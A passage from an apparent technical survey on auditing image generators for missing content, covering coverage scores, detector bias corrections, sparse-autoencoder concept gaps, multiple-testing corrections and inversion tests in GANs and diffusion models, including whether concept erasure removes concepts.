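With the same six real points and k = 1, suppose a generator produces 1 four times, 11 once and 20 once. Every real ball contains a generated point, so ordinary coverage is 6/6. Three of the copies of 1 can pair with 0, 1 and 2, but 11 can pair with only one of the three higher points, so matched coverage is 4/6 and the dropping score is 2/6. The fourth copy of 1 has no partner, so the collapse score is 1/6.

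Now suppose the generator produces a fifth 1 instead of the 11, so that nothing lies near the higher group. Matched and ordinary coverage both fall to 3/6, and the dropping score falls to zero because it excludes total absences. The same thing happened at the end of one of *CADMA*'s experiments. An auditor looking for absences therefore also needs the uncovered share, which is 1 minus ordinary coverage.

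*CADMA* reports scores for DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, at guidance scales of 1.5 and 4. At the higher setting, matched coverage rose from 78.6% to 82.6% and the dropping score fell from 8.7% to 3.5%. These changes suggest better completeness, but the collapse score rose from 4.2% to 14.5%, and the uncovered share, calculated from the other figures, rose slightly from 12.7% to 13.9%. Stronger guidance seems to have filled in thinly covered regions without reaching the empty ones.

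*CADMA* measured how far several scores fell from the correct value in four controlled tests, which moved samples between kinds or replaced them with outliers. The average error was 0.027 for matched coverage and 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Matched coverage's advantage over Clipped Coverage was small, and Clipped Coverage was slightly more accurate in one of the tests.

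### A ratio for each example

All of these scores are averages, so they don't directly show where the gaps are. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, estimate a value for each example x instead:

r(x) = 2p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p is the probability density of the real data at x and q is that of the generator. If the two are equal, r is 1. If the generator produces examples like x half as often as it should, r is 1.33. It is 1.82 at a tenth of the proper rate and 2 if the generator never produces them. The simpler ratio p/q would be infinite in that last case, which makes it hard to estimate. The bounded version is more stable, but its values for examples the generator rarely produces are close to its value for examples it never produces.

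Xu and colleagues train a neural network on real and generated samples, using a loss that is smallest when the network's output equals r. An auditor can then sort the real examples by the network's output, examine those closest to 2, and test whether they share a recorded attribute. The estimates are least reliable where data are scarce, which is often where rare kinds of examples lie. Xu and colleagues found errors even with simple bell curves, and they attribute these partly to the network extrapolating beyond its training points.

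### How many scores pass basic tests

Most new scores come with tests that their inventors chose. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) collected such tests from earlier work, added a few, and applied them all to six pairs of scores. Each pair had one score for quality and one for diversity, the property that recall and coverage measure. The tests used artificial data, so the right behavior was known, and the researchers wrote exact rules for passing. Some rules required a score to move in the right direction, and others required it to be close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases.

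No diversity score passed half of the 30 criteria. Recall passed 9, and coverage passed 13, which tied for the most among the diversity scores. The quality scores passed between 10 and 18, with density passing the most. Räisä and colleagues concluded that all current scores are flawed and that none can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

The total understates how useful coverage is for finding missing content. Two of the tests removed clusters, either one at a time or all together, with two criteria each. Coverage met all four criteria, while recall met only one. More worrying for an auditor, all six diversity scores failed to respond properly when the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension but matched in many others. The matching dimensions dominated the distances, so the scores could also fail to detect that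 a brain-scan generator never draws a small tumor.

Salvy and colleagues ran the tests on Clipped Coverage and disputed some of the rules. It scored 0.947 and 0.941 in two cases where the real and generated distributions were identical. The rules required at least 0.95, which they consider too strict. They object more substantially to a test in which the real data have five clusters. The generator first produces those five, then adds up to five invented ones. Because the sample stays at 1,000 points, each invented cluster leaves fewer points for the real ones. Clipped Coverage therefore falls, which is a failure under the rules.

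The score should fall if the auditor wants to know whether the generator produces each real kind often enough, because the invented kinds leave every real cluster with half its proper share. It should not fall if the auditor only wants to know whether the generator can produce each real kind. Räisä and colleagues accept either interpretation in some of their other tests, so Salvy and colleagues have a good case here. But even if the four disputed failures were reversed, Clipped Coverage would pass only 18 of the 30 criteria, up from 14.

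Räisä and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They concede that some tests may be irrelevant or flawed, and that an imperfect score can be useful. But they argue that too many tests would have to be discarded before any score passed nearly all the rest. They also defend using artificial data, arguing that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones.

### Choices that change the score

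The embedding determines which differences between samples affect the score. Naeem and colleagues scored a generator that covered the different spoken digits, using recordings converted into images. Coverage for the same recordings was 0.020 with features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs and 0.653 with features from an untrained network of the same type. The photographic features were badly suited to sound.

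A network trained on the relevant kind of image can help. Nishankar and colleagues tried to tell real brain scans from the diffusion model's, using each scan's distance from the average real scan. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, features from a network trained on medical images scored 0.819 and Inception features scored 0.555. But the paper also cites a study of four types of medical image in which networks trained on ordinary photographs came closer to experts' rankings of generators than medically trained networks did. The best check of a network is to remove something known from a set of real images and see whether the score falls.

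Scores also depend on the number of images. In one test by Räisä and colleagues, two distributions overlapped by exactly 20%. Every score changed with the size of the data set, many were still changing at around 10,000 points, and none was consistently close to 0.2. Random variation is a smaller problem in large samples. Salvy and colleagues found that the standard deviation of Clipped Coverage fell below 0.01 with 50,000 images.

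Increasing k makes the balls larger and raises coverage. For a perfect generator and sets of equal size, expected coverage is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.875 when k is 3 and 0.969 when k is 5. Scores are therefore comparable only if k, the sample sizes, the embedding and the reference set are the same. *CADMA* set k to 70 in most of its tests and to 20 in its large comparisons of generators, because small balls leave too few possible pairs even when the two distributions match.

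The reference set can have gaps, and if something is missing from it, no score based on it can detect that the model fails to produce that thing. The set can also be less varied than its size suggests. Neighboring slices of one patient's brain are nearly identical, so Nishankar and colleagues took one slice from each of 500 patients. When they instead took files in alphabetical order, two sets of real scans came from different scanning sites, and their distance measure registered a difference between them. Comparing two real sets before scoring generated samples is a simple way to catch this problem. With the better sampling, one real set covered 97.0% of the other, and the formula predicts 96.9%.

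### Why a small group barely moves the total

Suppose 1% of a reference set of 10,000 pictures show otters, and a generator never produces one but is otherwise perfect. With k at 5, coverage falls from about 0.969 to 0.959, a smaller change than moving k from 5 to 6 would cause. If the generator covers only 60% of the other pictures, missing every otter lowers the total from 0.600 to 0.594. The drop can't be traced to otters from the total alone.

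Salvy and colleagues detected smaller absences, but under ideal conditions. They compared two sets of real pictures of the same eight kinds of object and added trucks to only one set. Clipped Coverage fell as the share of trucks in that set rose to about 0.1%. The sets otherwise matched, so no other difference could hide the effect of the trucks.

An auditor can fix this by calculating coverage separately for each group, which takes almost no extra work if the reference pictures have labels. Total coverage is an average over all the real pictures, so the auditor can also average over just the otters. Coverage of 0 out of 100 for otters would stand out against 60% for everything else.

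But the reference set must contain enough members of the group. If otters make up 1% of a set of 500 pictures, there are five of them, so each otter has only four others as neighbors. With k at 5, the ball around each otter must reach some other animal, perhaps a beaver, and a generated beaver could fall inside it. The score would count the otter as covered even though the generator had never produced one. To avoid this, a group needs at least k + 1 members in the reference set, and preferably many more.

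## Finding out which things are missing

Calculating coverage separately for otters works only if the auditor already suspects that otters are missing and has labels for them. An auditor who doesn't know what might be missing can run many *detectors* on the real data and the generated outputs and compare the results. A detector is a classifier or learned feature that indicates whether a particular thing is present. If one detects fences in 10% of real photographs and 2% of generated ones, the generator may be leaving out fences.

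### Counting objects in bedrooms and churches

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, David Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. The network labels every pixel with one of 336 classes, such as bed, curtain or person. They then compared the average area each class covered in the two sets. A bedroom generator called WGAN-GP produced too few pixels of beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real photographs on those classes but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

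Any two samples differ a little, so they also compared two random samples of 10,000 real bedrooms. The small differences between these show how much noise to expect when nothing is missing.

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* summarizes its results as a *Fréchet Segmentation Distance*, which applies the FID formula to the area each object class covers in the images instead of to an embedding. The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Like total coverage, it doesn't show what is missing, and it gives large objects much more weight because the formula squares differences in area. If beds cover 20% of the average real image and 18% of the average generated one, the squared difference in means is 4, whereas losing every example of a class that covers 0.1% adds only 0.01.

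A class can cover too little area because the generator draws it less often, draws it smaller, or draws it so badly that the network doesn't recognize it. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took photographs containing the missing classes and had the generators reconstruct them as closely as possible. The generators left out the people and fences instead of distorting them, and drew the rest of the scene as if they had never been there, so someone judging image quality might notice nothing wrong.

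### Learning the list of concepts from images

A segmentation network can only report classes that people chose and labeled. A *sparse autoencoder* builds a much longer list without labels. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In this case the input is an image embedding *a*, and the network rebuilds it as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

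a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

The directions d are the same for every image, and the weights z, called *activations*, are the code. "Sparse" means that only a few activations can be above zero at once, so the network rebuilds embeddings best if each direction represents something that recurs in many images. It might rebuild the embedding of an otter from directions for wet fur, whiskers and water. But a direction may not correspond to one recognizable thing, and the directions are unlabeled, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one most strongly and decide what they have in common.

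In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions, which they call concepts. They trained it on embeddings of the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet. The embeddings came from DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabeled images. DINOv2 describes each image with 261 embeddings, and the autoencoder could use only five concepts for each embedding.

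They then took 10,000 captioned images from LAION, the web collection behind the generators they tested, and gave each generator the same captions. This means that the real and generated sets should have the same mix of subjects. For each concept, they calculated

δ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images)))

If the two means are equal, δ is 0.5. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. "Suppressed" here means only that the model underproduces the concept, whether or not it has learned it.

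A δ of 0.1 means that the average activation is lower by about 2.2, not that the generator produces something a tenth as often as it should. Suppose 1% of photographs contain a bird feeder, each with an activation of 10. The average is then 0.1, and a generator that never draws one gets a δ of 0.475. Rare concepts can therefore only reach the cut-off if the researchers rescale the differences first. The paper's appendix mentions a normalization step, with different settings for different analyses. Bohacek and colleagues prove that δ puts concepts in the same order as the raw differences do, so it is safer for ranking concepts than for measuring how much is missing.

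### What four image generators left out

The study tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. All four had more extreme values on the suppressed side than on the exaggerated side. Skewness, which is negative when the longer tail is on the low side, was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky. Kandinsky ran at a lower guidance scale than the others (4.0 instead of 7.5), which may partly explain its milder skew.

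All four models failed to draw plain white areas on documents, even when the caption mentioned them. Only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The researchers also looked for something that only one model exaggerated but found no clear example.

The δ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for version 2.1, 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the models share some gaps, probably because of their data, while other gaps are specific to one model. But comparing every model with the same set of real images also creates some correlation. If that set happens to contain unusually many pans, every model will seem to produce too few. Even if the differences were only sampling noise, equal in size for the real images and each model's images, the correlation would be about 0.5. The noise is probably small for common concepts, but not necessarily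 for rare ones. Comparing the two models in each pair with different halves of the real images would remove this effect.

Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors, especially when the models underproduced them. This fits the idea that generators learn rare things poorly. But the study measured rarity in a sample of 10,000 images, which is tiny compared with the training data and contains few examples of any rare concept.

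*Direct preference optimization* is a form of post-training that uses pairs of images in which people have marked the one they prefer. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained this way produced images whose activations were closer to those of the real images, which the study interprets as a better match with the training distribution. This is the most surprising result, because earlier research had suggested that post-training reduces variety.

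That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement, which compares each generated image with the one real image that has the same caption. Suppose a concept's activation is 0 in half of the real images for a caption and 2 in the other half. A generator that reproduces this variety at random will match the real activation half the time and differ from it by 2 the other half, for an average squared difference of 2. A generator that always produces an activation of 1 has an average squared difference of 1. Preference training could therefore reduce the distance by making images more typical, which would also reduce variety.

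To check individual findings, Bohacek and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 prompts about a missing concept, generated five images from each and reviewed the results by hand. Kandinsky generally failed to draw bird feeders, although parts such as a string or a holder sometimes appeared, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally failed to draw glossy DVD discs, while Kandinsky could. These checks are convincing because the researchers prompted for the objects directly and looked at the images themselves. But they cover only two of the 32,000 concepts, so they don't show how many of the other findings are false alarms.

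### Later uses and a test with known gaps

These four generators date from 2022 and 2023, so current generators may have different gaps. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to text, including model outputs, and tests it on collections with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres.

In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) compared sets of real photographs, which let them control what was missing. For example, one set of dog pictures included dogs with surfboards but none with motorcycles, and the other had the reverse. Their method compared how each concept's activations were distributed in the two sets, picked the five most distinctive concepts on each side and named them with common English words. They then used text embeddings to measure how similar the best of the five names was to the true answer.

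The average similarity was 0.56, slightly below the 0.58 that the name "pasture" scored when the true answer was "horse". The method therefore tends to find something related to the missing thing rather than the thing itself. The test is also generous because it scores the best of five names, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which name is best. In a harder test on ImageNet, where the missing class could be as little as 1% of the images, the average was 0.41.

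A second method, which did not depend on learned concepts, trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, captioned the ten most distinctive images from each set, and asked a language model to describe the differences. In a smaller comparison, this method scored 0.47 and the autoencoder scored 0.55. Combining their suggestions raised the score to 0.68, because each found some gaps that the other missed.

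### When a detector works better on photographs

Comparing detection rates between photographs and generated images only works if the detector is equally good on both. Suppose 20% of the images in each set contain an otter. If the detector recognizes the otter in 90% of those photographs but only 60% of those generated images, it will report otters in 18% of all the photographs and 12% of all the generated images. The generator will seem to produce a third too few images of otters, although it produces the right number.

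An auditor can correct for this after measuring two properties of the detector. *Sensitivity* is the share of pictures containing otters that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of pictures without otters that it leaves unflagged. The reported rate combines real detections and false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

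true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If specificity is 99% in both sets, the detector in the example reports 18.8% for the photographs and 12.8% for the generated images, and the correction turns both into 20%. But the auditor has to measure sensitivity separately on generated images, because using the photographs' 90% for both sets would give a corrected rate of only 13% for the generated images.

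*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured such a difference while comparing single images from a further-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the best of 16 images from the original. People judged that 75.9% of the first group and 70.4% of the second matched their prompts, a gap of 5.5 points. With a detector-based judge, the gap was 10.8 points. The judge passed 89.7% of the correct images from the trained version but only 78.9% of those from the original.

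The judge also passed 9.4% of the wrong images in the first group and 13.6% in the second. Correcting each group with its own error rates gives about 76% and 70%, in line with the human figures, as it must because the error rates come from the same images. Correcting both groups with the average error rates would give a gap of about 15 points, which is worse than no correction.

The false alarm rate can also differ between groups. A second automatic judge, a model that answers questions about images, passed 95.0% of the correct images in both groups, but it also passed 34.7% of the original model's wrong images and only 18.8% of the trained version's, and it measured almost no gap. A similar model had picked the best of the 16 images, so the wrong images it picked tended to be ones that such models wrongly pass.

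Detectors can also become less accurate as generators change. GenEval, a popular test, uses a detector trained on photographs to check whether an image matches its prompt. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of images from eight generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the detector-based score was 44.8%, close to the human score of 42.5%. For the much newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the detector-based score was 75.4%, while the human score was 93.1%. One likely cause is that the detector learned dining tables from photographs taken from above, with chairs or people around them, and fails to recognize a table that a newer model draws differently.

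Other researchers have found the same problem. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval's detector also often misses clearly visible objects in real photographs. If the detector missed the same share of objects in real and generated images, the error would largely cancel out when the two are compared, but the results from Kamath and colleagues suggest that it doesn't for newer generators.

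The same concern applies to the sparse autoencoder, which learned its concepts from photographs. If the texture of a generated document is slightly wrong, the document might activate the concept for white paper less strongly and a neighboring concept more strongly. One concept would then look suppressed and the other exaggerated, even though the generator had drawn the document. The bird-feeder test rules this out for bird feeders, but the skew across all 32,000 concepts could still be partly due to the autoencoder.

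Correcting for the detector's errors also adds uncertainty. Suppose an auditor finds 50 generated otters by hand and the detector flags 30 of them. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 46% to 74%, so the corrected rate in the earlier example could be from 16% to 26%, before allowing for other errors. The correction can work well with enough labeled images. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, used a related method to reduce the error in one measurement of StyleGAN2's output from 4.98% to 0.62%.

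If a generator never draws otters, the auditor has no generated otters on which to measure the detector's sensitivity, and false alarms can make the absence look like a mild shortage. Suppose 0.5% of photographs contain an otter, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It will flag about 1.4% of the photographs and 1% of the generated images, although every flag in the generated images is a false alarm. As with refusals, the auditor therefore needs to check both flagged and unflagged outputs by hand.

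### False alarms among thousands of concepts

Testing many concepts makes false alarms inevitable. At the usual 5% significance level, comparing 32,000 concepts would produce about 1,600 false alarms even if the generator matched the real images perfectly. If 1,000 concepts really differed and the test detected 80% of them, it would flag 800 real differences and about 1,550 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32,000 concepts, a result would need a p-value below about 0.0000016. The *Holm correction*, which is slightly less strict, applies that limit to the strongest result, divides by one fewer test for the next, and so on until a result fails. In Bhatnagar's study, the difference between the detector's gap and the human one had a p-value of 0.03 but was no longer significant after a Holm correction.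 Such corrections can be too strict for an auditor who only wants a list of candidates to investigate. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged concepts, for example to 10%.

Rare concepts are especially likely to look absent by chance. Suppose a concept is equally common in both sets and appears in five images in total. The probability that all five are real photographs is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Among 1,000 such concepts, about 31 would seem completely missing from the generator. A concept that appears in no generated images would have to appear in at least 20 real ones to pass the Bonferroni limit.

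The paper by Bohacek and colleagues gives a formula that bounds the likely error in each δ, but only for one concept at a time. With 10,000 images in each set and activations between 0 and 10, the formula gives a probability of at most 0.07% that an estimate is off by more than 0.05. Over 32,000 concepts, that would be about 21 estimates. The derivation also drops a factor of two, because it sums over 20,000 images but simplifies as if there were 10,000. Correcting this raises the limits to 3.7% and nearly 1,200 estimates. These are worst cases, and most concepts will have much smaller errors because their activations are usually zero.

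Comparing two real sets, as Bau and colleagues did, is a more direct way to estimate the number of false alarms. If that comparison flags 200 concepts, the auditor can expect about 200 false alarms when comparing one of those sets with generated images. But both sets consist of photographs, so this check doesn't detect a difference in sensitivity between photographs and generated images. The auditor can also generate new images and test only the concepts that the first round flagged, which greatly reduces the number of tests.

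### Concepts the detector never learned

A detector can't identify something it has no category for. If the 336 classes don't include otters, a segmentation network might label every otter as "animal", and a generator that replaced otters with dogs would have normal statistics. A list of 32,000 concepts reduces this problem, but Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method will still miss concepts that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly.

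Training a larger autoencoder may not be enough. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of sparse autoencoder makes assumptions about how a network represents concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts it can detect. An auditor can look for concepts the autoencoder misses by checking which real images it reconstructs badly. A classifier trained to separate real from generated images, like the one in *LatentDiff*, can also find differences that match no concept on the list, if the underlying embedding captures them.

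Even a complete list of single concepts would miss absent combinations. A generator might draw dogs and surfboards at the right rates but never together. Bohacek and colleagues found that generated images had about as many concept pairings as real ones, but a substantial portion of the pairings were different. Testing every pair would make chance findings much more common, since 32,000 concepts form about 512 million pairs.

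## Testing by inversion whether a model can reproduce a given example

A detector can show that a generator draws fences too rarely, but not whether it could draw the fence in a particular photograph. *Inversion* tests this directly. The auditor takes a real photograph x and searches for the latent input z that makes the generator G produce the closest match:

z* = the value of z that minimizes distance(G(z), x)

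The auditor then compares G(z*) with the photograph. If the best match shows the same church without its fence, the generator may be unable to draw that fence.

The choice of distance measure affects what counts as a close match. Comparing pixels alone penalizes a fence that has moved slightly to the left about as much as a missing one. Researchers often also compare features from an image-recognition network, because these change less when an object shifts.

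### Layer inversion

The usual search starts from some value of z, calculates how a small change to each of its numbers would affect the distance, adjusts them all to reduce it, and repeats. This works on small generators. But on Progressive GAN, which has 15 layers, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* found that the search quickly got stuck at inputs that no small change could improve, even though a much better match existed elsewhere.

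Bau and colleagues made the problem easier by splitting the generator in two. The early layers turn z into an intermediate representation r, a large grid of numbers, and the later layers, G_f, turn r into the image. Their method, *layer inversion*, searches for r instead of z:

1. Train an encoder, a network that takes an image and estimates the z behind it. The training images are the generator's own outputs, because the correct z is known for each of them. Bau and colleagues trained a small network to undo each layer, then joined these networks together and trained them as a whole.
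2. Run the encoder on the photograph to get a first guess at z, and run the early layers on that guess to get a starting value for r.
3. Adjust r to bring G_f(r) closer to the photograph, with a penalty for moving far from what the early layers computed.

They tried this on photographs the generators had been trained on, on similar photographs held back from training, and on unrelated scenes. A bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. A church generator made indoor scenes look like outdoor ones. It also lost some architectural styles, even when it kept the building's overall shape. The project's web page shows road vehicles, signs and monuments disappearing from reconstructions, just as people and fences do.

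### From a failed reconstruction to an absence

The argument that a generator cannot draw something has five steps:

1. The later layers can draw anything the whole generator can, because they only need the r that the early layers would have passed on.
2. Therefore, if the later layers cannot draw something, neither can the whole generator.
3. If the later layers could draw this photograph, the search would have found a close match.
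4. The search did not find one.
5. Therefore the generator cannot draw this photograph.

The first two steps follow logically, but the converse of the second is false. The later layers might be able to draw an otter from the right r, even if the early layers don't produce that r for any z. Layer inversion would then reconstruct a photograph of an otter perfectly, although the generator never draws one. Bau and colleagues therefore say their method shows "dropped modes, not positive capabilities".

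The third step is an empirical claim about the search. The test was to invert 100 of the church generator's own images, each of which some z must reproduce exactly. Searching for z directly gave poor reconstructions. The encoder alone did better, and the fourth-layer features computed from its guess had a 95.5% correlation with the true ones, but the images still differed visibly from the originals. Adjusting z from the encoder's guess helped only marginally. If a fence were missing from any of these reconstructions, the search could have been at fault. The full method recovered the images with an accuracy above 99%, so a fence missing from its reconstruction is much less likely to be a failure of the search.

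The weaker methods can still show what a generator can do. A search that changes only z always ends with an image that the whole generator can make, so if that image contains an otter, the generator can produce otters. If the later layers can reproduce an otter but no search over z finds one, it remains unknown whether the whole generator can produce otters.

The control used ordinary outputs, so it may not test whether the search can recover rare ones. If a generator draws a fence once in 1,000 images, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The encoder also learned from ordinary outputs, so its first guess may be poor for a rare image, and the third step of the method penalizes the search for moving far from that guess. A stricter control would use a detector to find some of the generator's rarest outputs and check that the search recovers them.

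Even a convincing failure to reproduce a photograph is evidence about only that photograph. A generator that can't reproduce one iron fence may still draw wooden ones, so a conclusion about fences in general requires testing many photographs of different fences.

### Reconstruction error as a measure of coverage

A generator that covers a group well should be able to closely reproduce most photographs of that group. Yu, Li and colleagues used this idea to compare coverage between groups of faces in *Inclusive GAN* (2020). For each photograph, they spent 400 steps searching for the z that best reproduced it, then recorded the remaining perceptual distance. A higher average distance for a group meant worse coverage.

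In one study, researchers trained StyleGAN2 on 30,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses and baldness. The inversion error tended to be higher for attributes that were rare or varied a lot in appearance. Its rank correlation with a combined measure of rarity and variety was 0.75.

They also changed the training to reduce these gaps. Because ordinary GAN training penalizes omissions only mildly, their version also generates a large pool of images, finds the one closest to each real photograph and trains the generator to bring the two closer. This matching can use all the photographs or only a chosen group. The table shows the average reconstruction error for two groups.

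| Photographs | StyleGAN2 | Matching all photographs | Matching only the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, used in training | 0.355 | 0.309 | 0.261 |
| Eyeglasses, new | 0.352 | 0.308 | 0.288 |
| Bald, used in training | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.189 |
| Bald, new | 0.305 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

Matching only the bald faces seems to give a large improvement, but the extra benefit disappears on new photographs. The generator apparently learned to reproduce those training photographs more closely, but not bald people in general. For eyeglasses, less than half of the extra benefit carried over to new photographs. An auditor should therefore measure reconstruction error on photographs the generator has never seen.

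Comparing the error between groups is less reliable than comparing two generators on the same photographs, because some photographs are easier to reproduce than others. StyleGAN2's error for bald faces in the training set was 0.301, almost the same as its overall error of 0.303. Its recall, calculated here with a cluster-based method, was only 0.461 for bald faces, compared with 0.730 overall. The two recall figures come from samples of different sizes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Bald faces may be easier to reproduce because they have less hair.

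Part of the improvement in the table is also explained by the new training, which minimizes the same kind of perceptual distance that the test measures. Recall, which uses different features, also improved. On new photographs of bald people, it rose from 0.424 with StyleGAN2 to 0.670 with general matching and 0.810 with group matching. The increase from general to group matching conflicts with the unchanged reconstruction error, so it isn't clear whether matching only bald faces improved their coverage more than general matching did.

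Yu and colleagues ran one test in which all the possible kinds of image were known, using colored images that each combined three handwritten digits. StyleGAN2 produced 940 of the 1,000 possible combinations, and their own model produced 997. But they counted the combinations with a classifier and did not report reconstruction errors, so the test doesn't show how much the error rises when a kind of image is missing.

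Ghosh, Zietlow and colleagues (2021) noticed a similar pattern in *InvGAN*, where they trained a generator and an encoder together. Their reconstructions were worse for rare features such as microphones and hats, and they concluded that even well-designed generators lacked the capacity to cover the data. But their encoder estimates the latent input in a single pass, with no further search, so it might also have caused the poor reconstructions.

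### When a search has too much freedom

A close match means less when the search can change more of the generator's internal values. StyleGAN first converts z into a style code and normally feeds the same code to every layer. Many inversion methods use a different code for each layer, which makes a match easier to find. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the resulting codes can be unlike any the generator uses in normal operation. Reconstructing an otter from such codes doesn't show that the generator would ever produce one in normal operation.

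*Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) finds the latent input for which the original generator's output most closely matches a given photograph, then keeps that input fixed and retrains the generator until it reproduces the photograph. A second training objective keeps the generator's other outputs stable. The retrained generator can reproduce hairstyles, facial tattoos and jewelry that were absent from the original training set.

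This is sensible for photo editing, which the method was designed for, and it helps with people underrepresented in the training data. But it can't test what the original generator left out, because the generator learns the tattoo from the test photograph. A search with enough freedom can reproduce almost anything, so an auditor needs to state exactly what the search was allowed to change.

### Inversion in diffusion models

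The latent input of a GAN is much smaller than the image, so there are many images that no latent input can produce. A diffusion model starts from noise as large as the image it denoises. Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoises a compressed version of the image, and both this version and the starting noise contain 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

Some versions of the denoising process add no new randomness, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. An auditor can then run the steps in reverse. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the image and the auditor moves the image toward more noise, until only a starting latent remains. Running the model forward from that latent should bring back the original image. With perfect arithmetic, it would do so for any image, whether or not the model had learned what the image shows.

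In practice the reconstruction sometimes fails. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Instability in Diffusion ODEs*, attribute this to small numerical errors that grow as the model runs forward. They trace the growth to how a diffusion model distributes probability over its outputs, with most of it in small, scattered regions and almost none in the large areas between them. To spread so little probability over those areas, the model has to stretch the space of latents there, which also stretches any error in the latent. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, images with more of this stretching tended to have larger reconstruction errors.

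A poor reconstruction from a diffusion model is only weak evidence that the model cannot produce the image. It may just mean that the image is unlike most of what the model produces. A good reconstruction doesn't show much by itself either, because nearly every image has some latent. A more useful test is whether the model could plausibly start from that latent in normal use.

### Does an erased concept leave a likely latent?

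*Concept erasure* retrains or edits a text-to-image model so that it stops drawing a particular thing, such as a church. When asked for a church, the erased model typically produces a different but coherent picture. Erased models are a useful test case for inversion because erasure is meant to remove the concept, but the model may still be able to produce it.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried to recover six concepts, including churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench (a fish) and Van Gogh's style, by inverting real images of each concept in the erased models. They measured the quality of the reconstruction and the likelihood of the latent.

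They measured quality in decibels and counted 25 or more as high quality, where 25 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6% of the full brightness range. They report that the erased models reached this threshold. Images with fine detail, such as brick churches and Van Gogh's brushwork, came out somewhat worse than parachutes against a plain sky.

The model draws its starting latents from a standard normal distribution, so the likelihood of a latent z follows from a formula. Its negative logarithm is

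NLL(z) = (d/2) × ln(2π) + (length of z)² / 2

where d is 16,384. A random latent has a length of about 128, which gives an NLL of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The lowest possible NLL, about 15,060, belongs to a latent made up entirely of zeros. That is technically the most likely single point, but it produces a poor image, because random draws are never anywhere near it and the model never trained on such inputs. A "likely" latent therefore has to mean a typical one, with an NLL close to 23,250.

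Even ordinary photographs give slightly atypical latents, so Rusanovsky and colleagues used them as a baseline. They measured how far the NLLs of the erased concept's latents were from those of random latents, and divided this by the same distance for photographs of other things. A ratio of 1 means the erased concept's latents are no less typical than those of the other photographs. They gave 43 as an example of a ratio that would show successful erasure. The highest ratio they found was 2.49, when one method was used to erase parachutes, and many ratios were close to those of the original model. They concluded that none of the methods had truly removed the concepts.

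### The shuffled church

Inversion might work on any image, in which case we would learn nothing about churches from these results. To check, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model partly reproduced the shuffled picture. When they put the squares of the reconstruction back in order, its measured similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's.

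But the test did separate the two images. The shuffled picture reached only 15 decibels, a typical error of about 18%, and its latent had an NLL of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. The shuffled picture's NLL was about seven standard deviations above the average for random latents, and the church's was about two below. Rusanovsky and colleagues take this as evidence that their measure gives sensible results.

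The result is reassuring, but it comes from a single image, and the measure has a more basic weakness. The formula depends only on the length of z, not on how its numbers are arranged. A latent whose numbers formed the outline of a church would get a typical score if rescaled to a length of 128, although a random draw would almost never look like that. So the test can't rule out that the inverted latent itself contains the picture and the model only cleans it up.

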